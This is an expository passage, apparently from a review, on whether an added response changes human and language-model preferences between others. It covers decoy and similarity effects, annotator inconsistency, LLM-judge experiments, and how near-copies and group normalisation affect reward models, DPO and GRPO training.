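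High correlations show that people react similarly to responses from related models, but not that one response changes the choice between two others. Testing that requires comparing menus. Suppose S is a response from Claude 2.0 and T is a response from an unrelated model. Some menus with S and T also have a response from Claude 2.1, and others have no relative of S. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated response as the participant's choice and calculated the odds of choosing T over S in each kind of menu. Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds should be the same. If the people who choose a near-copy of S would mostly have chosen S otherwise, adding the near-copy should shift the odds towards T.

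| Relation | Pairs of models | Correlation between ratings | Shift in log-odds towards T (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 2 | 0.50 | +0.17 (−0.06 to 0.39) |
| Sizes from one generation | 6 | 0.27 | −0.03 (−0.19 to 0.11) |
| Other models from one lab | 6 | 0.33 | +0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16) |

None of the three shifts is clearly different from zero. For sizes, the interval rules out an increase of more than about 12% in the odds of choosing T. Among the fourteen pairs of models, the shift is clear only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, at +0.40 (0.08 to 0.69), which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. This result is more believable than a single clear result among fourteen would normally be, because the ratings of these two models were also unusually closely correlated, and one would expect the largest shift in such a pair.

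But as with the Beethoven recordings, even this shift can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people have fixed preferences: 50 prefer S to T, and 50 prefer T to S. An unrelated third response might become the favourite of 15 people from each side, leaving 35 choosing S and 35 choosing T. A near-copy of S appeals mostly to people who already prefer S, so it might become the favourite of 22 from their side and 8 from the other, leaving 28 choosing S and 42 choosing T. The odds of choosing T over S are then 1.5, which matches the Claude result, although the 100 people's preferences between S and T are still evenly split.

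Bakshi and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using the averages, spreads and correlations of the real ratings. It predicted a shift of +0.20 for versions, and the observed shift was +0.22 after they excluded menus with a tie for the top rating. The similarity effect can therefore explain the result without menu-dependence. Detecting menu-dependence would require knowing how often people rated T above S when a relative of S was present, whichever response they rated highest.

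### A worse text beside a similar one

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's preference between two chatbot responses changes when a third is added. Researchers have run such tests on language models. For example, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) keeps two responses fixed and swaps the third. The nearest equivalent for human annotators is an experiment with search documents in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018).

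Eickhoff asked crowdworkers to rank three documents by their relevance to a topic. Document A was relevant and B was not. For some workers the third document was C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well. For others it was D, which was also irrelevant but resembled neither A nor B. The experiment used 50 such sets from each of three collections: web pages, news articles and medical research papers. Workers ranked B first 12% of the time when the third document was D, and 35% of the time when it was C.

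This is a large effect, more than twice the average that Huber and colleagues found with beers and cars, and it is the best evidence that an extra text can alter how annotators judge the others. But no condition had only A and B, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from C helping B and how much from D hurting B. First-place counts are also not enough to tell fully how workers ranked A against B. With D present, 12% of workers ranked B first, but anyone who ranked the documents D, B, A also put B above A. Some of the change could come from those workers.

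The workers may also have had a sensible reason to favour B. They saw only a brief description of the topic, and might have inferred from two similar documents out of three that the topic's author had that subject in mind. If so, they learned something about the task from C, much as Sen's guest learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

C was probably an essential addition, like most of the decoys in the product experiments, because a worker who ranks A above B and finds C worse than B has a new worst document. The experiment is therefore evidence of menu-dependence, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a middling document.

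Eickhoff also collected labels for 4,500 topic-document pairs and compared them with expert judgements. On three sets of medical papers, labels from the decoy screens matched the experts' labels 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 79% for documents that workers judged one at a time. The whole gap can't be attributed to the decoys, because the tasks also differed. Workers on the decoy screens ranked three documents, and only their top choice counted as relevant, while the other workers gave each document a yes or no. A fair comparison would need rankings of three documents without a decoy.

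Outside experiments, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys in the records of 841 search sessions. They compared results that had a decoy nearby, meaning a similar but much less relevant result, with similar results without one. After they adjusted for the result's position, the task and the user, the odds of a click were between 1.2 and 2.4 times as high for results with a decoy, depending on the dataset. Before the adjustment, the difference was significant in only one of the three datasets.

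Users also gave these results higher usefulness scores, but the analysis gave a score of 0 to any result the user had not clicked, so more clicks would raise the average even if nobody's opinion of a page had changed. The decoys were also not placed at random, so results that happen to have a worse near-copy beside them may differ from the comparison results in other ways, including quality.

In the dataset that included task difficulty, the association was strong for easier tasks and almost absent for harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people think more carefully about hard tasks. It may also be harder to notice that one result is worse than another when the subject is difficult. Under either explanation, decoys would matter less for long technical answers than for simple ones, though clicks on search results may not reflect how annotators read.

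### How often people disagree with themselves

In the three-day repeat for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants were more consistent when their first preference was strong. They picked the same response again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. They could also answer that the two responses were about the same, so the other answers were not all reversals.

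The overall agreement of 68% is consistent with people having real preferences and expressing them with some error. If an annotator picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, and each judgement is independent of the last, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement gets closer to 50% as preferences weaken, and an extra response could most easily change these weak preferences.

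Suppose 32% of answers change when the same menu is repeated, and 37% change when the second menu has an extra response. An experiment would need about 1,400 repeated comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the extra response raised the figure to 42%, about 360 of each kind would be enough. These numbers assume independent judgements, so an experiment in which each person judges many pairs would need more.

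The baseline comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true rate of agreement could be between about 57% and 79%. The pairs were also unusual, because each contained one response that used the participant's personal information and one that did not, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Agreement could well be lower for two similar responses from one model.

An experimenter can reduce the problem by comparing how many answers change in each direction, as Huber and colleagues did in their two-week repeat, instead of counting only the total number of changes.

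*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking annotators why they chose a response would reveal menu effects. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, they were shown the response they had rejected on the next page, told they had chosen it, and asked to explain why. In 91% of these 200 cases, they did not point out the swap.

One participant preferred an answer that explained how the name "morning star" came to be associated with Lucifer. When the next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. If people can sincerely defend a response they rejected, their explanations are poor evidence of what influenced the original choice. If a decoy changed an annotator's preference, the annotator would probably give a plausible reason that did not mention the decoy.

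The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, which doesn't happen in ordinary data collection. The explanation page also showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other to notice the swap. Swaps counted as detected only if participants explicitly objected. Some may have noticed without objecting, since some gave reasons that fitted their original choice and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

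### When there may be no preference to change

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many annotations do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where people often answer questions they have no view about and give a different answer months later. If an annotator has no preference between two greetings, adding a third can still change which one they pick, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference.

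Some people in PRISM rated nearly the same thing more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such cases, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, but the prompts were less similar. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

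In 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, the prompt, model and response were identical each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 (57%) as having no real preference behind them. In one, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, they thought the person had formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had in mind.

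The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the ratings disagreed, so it does not mean that most annotations express no real preference. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. Their claim is strongest for generic replies and for questions about values.

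They also argue that the inconsistency is biased. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent annotators will therefore tend to have high averages even if their judgement is no better, and removing inconsistent annotators might replace one bias with another.

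There seems to be no separate published reply, but Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. One is that better statistical models could absorb the inconsistency by giving each annotator their own noise level. They answer that a single noise level cannot distinguish a response with no preference behind it from one that depends on the wording, and that the two need different treatment. Another objection is that the annotators were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the prompt's content and wording.

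Menu-dependence is another possible explanation, since the reply to "Hello" may have appeared beside different responses each time. A plain greeting could deserve 100 beside two broken replies and 50 beside two warmer ones, especially if people use the slider to show how the responses compare. One would want to know what else was on the screen before concluding that this annotator had no opinion of the greeting.

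## Evidence from language-model judges

A language model can judge the same responses hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others, whereas a person who rates a response twice may remember the first rating. An experimenter can therefore change one response on the menu and keep everything else the same. The results matter even if people behave differently, because developers also train models on language models' judgements, such as GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback.

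### Swapping the third response

The simplest test is in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which used UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. Two sizes of Llama 3 ranked responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D, and the researchers counted how often the order of A and B reversed. A came before B in the prompt both times, so a fixed preference for earlier responses could not by itself cause a reversal.

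| Judge | Reversals with C or D listed last | Reversals with C or D listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The test did not run the same menu twice as a baseline, so we don't know how many of these reversals would have happened anyway. A judge that randomly departs from its usual order of A and B in 6% of rankings will reverse the order in about 11% of repeats. The same two models were also inconsistent when they compared responses in pairs. The smaller model preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the larger model did so in 7.6%. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't help. A fairer baseline would then be to reword C slightly without making it better or worse.

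The effect of position is less likely to be noise. Both judges reversed A and B about 6.5 points more often when the changing response came first. This may be because Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so the changing response can affect how the model processes A and B only if it comes before them. If it comes last, it can affect only the ranking that follows. Human annotators can look back at an earlier response after reading a later one, so there is no reason to expect the same gap in their rankings.

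The results do not include the judges' rankings of C and D, so we can't tell when adding them was an inessential expansion, which would require both to fall between A and B. This happens in one in six random orders of four responses, and in those cases A and B are furthest apart and a reversal is least likely. Most of the reversals therefore probably involved a new best or worst response, a case that independence of inessential expansions does not cover.

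### Separating the effect from noise

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. One task was to match a bank customer's message to the right type of request. For each text, they compared the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label before and after adding a third label.

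Jev gives slightly different probabilities each time it runs, which makes shifts look larger than they are. To correct for this, the team squared each observed shift and subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeat runs, which on average leaves the square of the real shift. For texts where both labels had a reasonable chance, the typical real shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the added label, and the typical noise was 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 or more in the two main tasks.

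Almost all of these additions were essential. The menu started with the correct label and its strongest rival, so nearly any other label would be a new worst option. The exception was a paraphrase of the rival, which should roughly tie with it. Adding the paraphrase produced the largest shift, mostly because the two wordings split the probability that the rival used to have. The correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%.

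A label that resembled the rival also took probability mainly from the rival, as in the similarity effect. The team found no attraction effect. As with Llama 3, the added label had more influence when it came first, at least if it resembled one of the two original labels.

The direction of the shift differs between models. Adding unrelated labels to Jev's menu, up to 255 options, lowered the odds of the correct label over its rival. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeats the test on an open model and finds the opposite. Each doubling of the number of options raised the log-odds of the correct label by 0.24 to 0.54, and by more after fine-tuning.

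Choosing a label is a different task from judging a response, and Jev is not a chatbot. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model that saw all the labels in its prompt, which is closer to how language models usually judge responses. Adding one label typically shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10, and it had no run-to-run noise. These results are good reason to expect menu-dependence in machine judges, but they are very weak evidence about people.

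### A near-copy on a menu of three

Bakshi and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges of chatbot responses. They drew 200 English prompts at random from Chatbot Arena and collected responses from eight models, including two pairs that differed in version, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two pairs that differed in size. Each judge saw a prompt with two or three anonymous responses and named the best one. Together, the judges made 138,400 judgements.

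Let S and S′ be responses from two related models, and T and U responses from two other labs. The test compares the odds of choosing T over S on two menus:

δ = log [ P(T) ÷ P(S) ] with S′ on the menu − log [ P(T) ÷ P(S) ] with U on the menu

As in the PRISM test, Luce's choice axiom implies no shift, so δ is zero. If S′ takes its choices mostly from S, δ is positive.

The menu with U serves as a placebo, and U needs to be about as strong as S′. Suppose a judge picks a letter at random in 30% of judgements, and in the other 70% follows Luce's axiom and favours T over S by 3 to 1. If a weak third response gets 20% of the non-random choices, T gets 52% of all choices and S gets 24%, so the odds are 2.2 to 1. If a strong one gets 80%, T gets 20.5% and S gets 13.5%, so the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. The odds change only because random picks make up a larger share of the choices for S and T when the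 third response is strong. Bakshi and colleagues therefore chose U from the model whose score was closest to that of S′.

Averaged over the four judges, δ was +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so the near-copy raised the odds of T over S by about 11%. Choosing U at random instead gave the same average. The first two judges' scores had determined which models were closest in strength, but the other two judges also averaged +0.10. A difference in strength is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

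These figures pool the choices over all 200 prompts. Bakshi and colleagues also compared the odds separately for each prompt and then combined the results. Within a prompt, the responses were fixed and each judge saw each menu three times. The average shift fell to +0.03, and its interval includes zero.

| Judge | Shift pooled over prompts (95% interval) | Shift within prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
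| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Average | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

### How pooling over prompts can imitate a menu effect

A judge can obey Luce's axiom on every prompt and still appear to violate it when someone adds the prompts together. Suppose there are two prompts, one asking for code and one for a poem. S and S′ come from related models that are both good at code, while T and U come from models that are both good at poems. The judge always favours S over T by 2 to 1 on code, and T over S by 2 to 1 on poems. Each menu gets 100 judgements per prompt:

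| Prompt | Third response | S | Third | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | S′ | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Code | U | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Poem | S′ | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Poem | U | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | S′ | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Both | U | 70 | 65 | 65 |

No judgement in this example depends on the menu, since the odds between S and T on each prompt are the same whichever response is third. S′ and U are also equally strong overall, with 65 choices each. But in the totals, T beats S by 70 to 65 when S′ is on the menu and loses by 65 to 70 when U is. The shift is +0.15 in log-odds, larger than the one Bakshi and colleagues found. The shift arises because S′ takes most of its choices on code prompts, where S would have won most of its own.

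The real data show the pattern this explanation requires. A model's success on a prompt correlated at 0.35 with that of another version of the same model and 0.27 with that of another size, but only 0.09 with that of an unrelated model. Pooling probably explains a good part of the +0.10, but it can't explain the shifts that GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 showed within prompts. The other two judges showed no clear shift within prompts, and all four are cheaper models than the strongest available in late 2026.

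Even the shifts within prompts may not reflect a change in a judge's preference between S and T, because the judges' answers varied from run to run. If GPT-4.1 nano favours S on some runs and T on others, a near-copy of S may be chosen mostly on runs where the judge would otherwise have chosen S, as happened with the second Beethoven recording. Because the judges named only their favourite, we can't tell how they would have ranked S against T on the runs where they chose the near-copy. We also can't tell whether S′ or U was inessential, since either could have been a judge's best or worst response.

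In PRISM, which used human judges, the odds of choosing an unrelated model over Claude 2.0 were higher when Claude 2.1 was also on the menu. But each participant wrote their own prompt and rated the responses once, so nobody can repeat the comparison within a prompt. If Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 did well on the same prompts, pooling the prompts could have produced some of that shift too.

### Decoys among products and job candidates

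In earlier experiments, researchers gave language models the decoy problems that psychologists had given people. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, asked models to choose between frying pans, phones, cars or houses described by price and quality. They then added a decoy and measured how much the target's share of the answers changed.

Only five of the fourteen results for seven models were positive, the direction that the attraction effect predicts. The original GPT-3 chose the target 15 to 17 percentage points less often with a decoy present. Random guessing would produce about the same drop, because a guesser picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. Models trained to follow instructions gave larger positive results, but not consistently. For Mistral-Instruct, the decoy raised the target's share by 24 points when the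 target was the more expensive option and lowered it by 3 points when it was the cheaper one. Flan-T5 showed roughly the reverse. The target's share rose by 20 points when it was cheaper and fell by 18 when it was more expensive, which looks more like a shift towards low prices than an attraction effect.

Valkanova and Yordanov found a more consistent effect when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between candidates for each of six jobs. For a nursing job, the target had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the competitor had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than the target on both. Both models' choices depended heavily on the order of the candidates, so they tested every order and averaged the results. Adding the decoy made the target more likely to be chosen for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. For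 the sixth job, mechanical engineer, the effect appeared with GPT-4 when they gave the decoy the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

The nursing decoy was an essential addition. The prompt called the two kinds of experience equally important, and the decoy had seven years in total while the others had nine. The decoy would rank above the competitor only if patient care counted more than twice as much as clinical decision-making. In a test closer to an inessential addition, GPT-4 also chose the target more often when the third candidate had one year of clinical decision-making and eight of patient care, which put the target in the middle. That candidate has nine years in total, so for a judge who adds up the years, all three tie and the addition is inessential. But a judge who thinks one year is too little would rank that candidate last.

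Later work suggests that these effects extend beyond two old models. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models and found similarity, attraction and compromise effects, as well as repulsion, in which a decoy helps the competitor instead of the target. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that twelve models, including the newer GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose premium products more often when the wording emphasised pleasure instead of function. That study did not change the menu, and there appears to be no decoy experiment on the strongest models of late 2026.

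These results add little to what we know about people. The models' training text probably includes descriptions of the original decoy experiments, so a model that answers like Huber's students may be repeating a pattern from that text. Each option was also described by two attributes, like Huber's beers, rather than by a long text.

### Ranking several answers in one prompt

A full ranking is more informative than a single choice because it also gives the order of the other options. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice questions, then removed one answer and had the models rank the remaining three. They scored how similar the two orders of those three answers were, with 100 meaning identical.

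GPT-4o scored 81 and Llama 3 70B scored 66 after a randomly chosen wrong answer was removed. Removing the correct answer instead lowered their scores to 66 and 50. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three reduces the score from 100 to 67, so if every change were a single swap, a score of 81 would mean that more than half of GPT-4o's rankings changed.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a test with inessential options. GPT-4o ranked the correct answer first in 84% of questions. In those cases, two of the three wrong answers were in the middle of its ranking, so a wrong answer removed at random had a two in three chance of being inessential. The reordering was too common to come only from the other third of removals.

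But removing an answer also moves the later ones up a place, which can itself change the judge's choice. When the researchers showed GPT-4o two answers and then swapped their order, it chose the same answer only 67% of the time, so some of the changes that look like menu-dependence are probably position effects. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the order of the responses as a source of error whenever a judge sees several at once. There is also often no good reason to prefer one wrong answer to another, so many of the reversals may involve answers between which the model had no real preference. People might be just as inconsistent when ranking four wrong answers to a chemistry question, but the experiment is poor evidence about how they rank responses they have views on.

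Removing an option can also change a model's answers to survey questions. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a model asked how important family is assigned 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without the option "not at all important", which the model had hardly ever chosen, the figures became 75% and 15%, and the odds between the two fell from 12:1 to 5:1. "Not very important" was now the most negative answer available, so it may have taken on a stronger meaning. People filling in a survey might read the scale the same way.

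Ratings can also depend on other visible text. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six language models rate the same answer from 1 to 5, with and without comments from six imaginary people who had discussed the question. The comments raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so a dataset that averages several judges could hide such effects because they partly cancel out. The comments were not rival responses, so the idea of an inessential expansion does not apply to them.

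Other text in the prompt can also help a judge. In the same experiment, judges gave correct answers a score of 4 or 5 in 73.3% of cases without a reference answer, and in 97.5% of cases with a correct one. A correct new response might help in a similar way, though the judge would first have to recognise that it was correct.

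## What a new response changes in training

Developers use rankings of responses to decide what a language model should say more often. A new response can change how training treats the older ones, even if every judge's opinion of them stays the same. This can happen when developers add the response to the data for a reward model or to a menu from which annotators pick their favourite, or when the model generates it during training.

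### Near-copies in the data for a reward model

Suppose a developer has collected comparisons between three responses, a, b and c, then adds an exact copy of c and collects comparisons for the copy too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding the copy can change which response gets the highest reward. In the paper's example, 40% of annotators tend to prefer a to b and b to c, 30% tend to prefer c to a and a to b, and the other 30% tend to prefer b to c and c to a. Each annotator's votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, with some random error.

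| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The totals include half a win for each response against itself. Since b beats c more often than a does, counting c twice helps b relative to a. Bradley–Terry scores increase with total wins, so a's fitted score goes from about 0.12 above b's to about 0.10 below it. A copy is always an inessential addition, so this reversal violates independence of inessential expansions. The developer would train the model to prefer b, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

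A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging their votes, but near-copies are harder. If the developer merges only responses closer than some cutoff, a response just beyond the cutoff still counts as separate. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones as a kind of continuity. For any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an old one changes no old response's reward by more than δ. The new response's reward must also be within δ of the reward of the response it resembles.

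The definition assumes that vote shares in the data match those in the population. When there are few votes, comparisons involving a near-copy add useful evidence, and the rewards should respond to them. The definition covers far fewer additions than the axiom, since most inessential additions are not near-copies. But it limits changes in the rewards themselves, while the axiom protects only their order.

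Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test, as the example shows. To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. They measure closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent each text as a point in space.

Suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Someone then adds a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1). The near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two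 responses' weights. In the example with a, b and c, the copy would share c's weight, and a would stay ahead.

The proof that this method is robust assumes that an annotator's opinion changes only gradually as the text changes. This assumption is reasonable for style but often wrong for facts. Two answers to a sum may differ by one digit and have almost the same embedding, yet only one is right.

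Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions that emphasised romance got the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put art ahead of romance. Under weighted training, the average rewards changed little when the near-copies were added.

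The demonstration used one prompt, simulated annotators, and descriptions that the researchers had deliberately sorted by topic. They point out that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably be more balanced, and that the experiment doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, while the theory assumes many comparisons for every pair.

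A stable reward can still be wrong, because pairwise votes do not measure how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any method, the gap between the fitted rewards and the population's average rewards can be arbitrarily large, even with two types of annotator and two responses.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Annotators sometimes see several responses and name only the best. The usual reward model for such data assumes Luce's choice axiom. It gives each response a score s, and sets the chance that an annotator picks it to

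P(A from the menu) = e^s(A) ÷ (sum of e^s over every response on the menu)

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two, it can reward the less popular kind of response. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, was an early paper to show this problem.

Suppose 60% of people like detailed answers, 40% like short ones, and nobody has a preference between answers of the same kind. When the menu has one of each, the detailed answer gets 60% of the choices, so its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. Adding a second detailed answer splits the people who like detail, so each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one still gets 40%. The short answer's score is now higher than each of the others by the natural logarithm of 40/30, or 0.29. A developer who trains a model on these scores will teach it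 to give short answers, which most people like less.

The reversal is another example of the similarity effect, like the one with the second recording of Beethoven's Eighth. The reward model cannot represent this effect because it assumes Luce's axiom.

Xu and colleagues also worked out when this happens in general. Only menus with both kinds of answer are informative. With enough data, the reward model will favour short answers if the average share of detailed answers in these mixed menus is larger than the share of people who like detail. For example, if the model writing the answers produces detailed ones 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, detailed answers make up 66% of the mixed menus on average. Short answers win if fewer than 66% of people like detail. So a model that already writes mostly what people want makes the problem worse, because the votes for those answers are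 split among more of them.

They then trained reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for information 70% of the time and for a concise answer otherwise. When each menu had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, and the concise answers usually scored higher. The simulated annotators still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each got only about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

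Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild for reward models trained on pairs, because a pair never contains two answers that compete for the same votes. In their example, a detailed answer gets 60% of the votes against any short answer, however many of each are in the data. But they consider only two kinds of response, and copying either kind never changes which one wins more often on average. With three kinds, such as a, b and c, copying one can help another more than the third. That is why Procaccia and colleagues found that a copy could change the order even when judges saw only pairs.

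Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. It makes the same error as the reward model when menus have more than two answers. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) fail even on pairs, because they score each answer by the probability that the model gives it.

Inclusive learning is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. To match a 60–40 vote, it makes each detailed answer 1.5 times as likely as each short one. If there are ten possible answers of each kind, the model gives a detailed one 60% of the time, as intended. But if there are 100 short answers instead of ten, it gives a detailed one only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. In practice the bias is more likely to favour long answers, because they can be phrased in more ways than short ones.

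Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice from a larger menu into several pairs, but warn that this may also have flaws. The simplest version, in which the chosen answer beats each of the others, does not fix their example. Each detailed answer beats the short one in the 30% of cases where annotators choose that detailed answer, and loses in the 40% where they choose the short one. In the other 30%, they choose the other detailed answer, and the data contain no comparison between the two answers they rejected. The score gap is therefore still 0.29 in favour of the short answer. Full rankings would fix this, because the 60% who like detail would rank both detailed answers above the short one. InstructGPT's contractors ranked every response on their menus, so their data did not have this problem.

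Later work has mostly kept the underlying assumption. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still presents the Bradley–Terry formula as the standard way to learn rewards from preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people judge a response by how far it falls short of the best alternative they can imagine. However, it uses the same formula to turn scores into choices and does not test the effect of adding a response.

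### Scoring a response against its group

Once a developer has a reward model, or a program that can check answers, the language model can learn from responses that it generates itself. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of responses, often between 4 and 16. The reward model or program scores each response on its own, and GRPO then compares the scores within the group:

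advantage of a response = (its reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group is therefore a menu for the aggregation rule, although each response is scored separately.

A response's advantage can change sign because of another response in the group. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. The mean is 0.47, so training discourages the response with reward 0.4. If the model happens to generate a fourth response with a reward of 0, the mean falls to 0.35 and training encourages the 0.4 response, although the lowest and highest rewards haven't changed.

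| Rewards in the group | Advantage of 0 | Advantage of 0.4 | Advantage of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 1 | −1.14 | −0.16 | 1.30 |
| 0, 0, 0.4, 1 | −0.86 | 0.12 | 1.59 |

This does not break the axiom, because the order of the three responses stays the same. With a single reward, GRPO always preserves the order, because it subtracts the same number from every reward in the group and divides all the results by another.

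The change of sign also matters less than it seems, because the rest of the group comes from the same model, so some groups will have an extra bad response and others an extra good one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that if GRPO only subtracted the mean, training would on average push toward higher expected reward, as ordinary training with a reward model does. The other responses would add noise to each step without changing the objective.

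Dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective. In a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse −1, whether their rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.41 and 0.40. Vojnovic and Yun note that this turns the rewards into pairwise comparisons like those in Nash learning from human feedback. In larger groups, the size of a reward difference matters, but only relative to how much the rewards for that prompt vary.

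### Why developers compare responses within a group

GRPO's main attraction is that it takes less compute than an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, then compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group mean for this comparison, so it needs no second model. Subtracting a typical reward is a standard way to make learning less noisy.

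The case for dividing by the standard deviation is less settled. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the spread of rewards on a prompt indicates how sharply the best direction for training changes there, so dividing by it makes steps smaller where large ones would be risky. The paper proves that this speeds up learning under certain conditions. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) points out that when the rewards in a group barely differ, the division magnifies small differences that may be noise.

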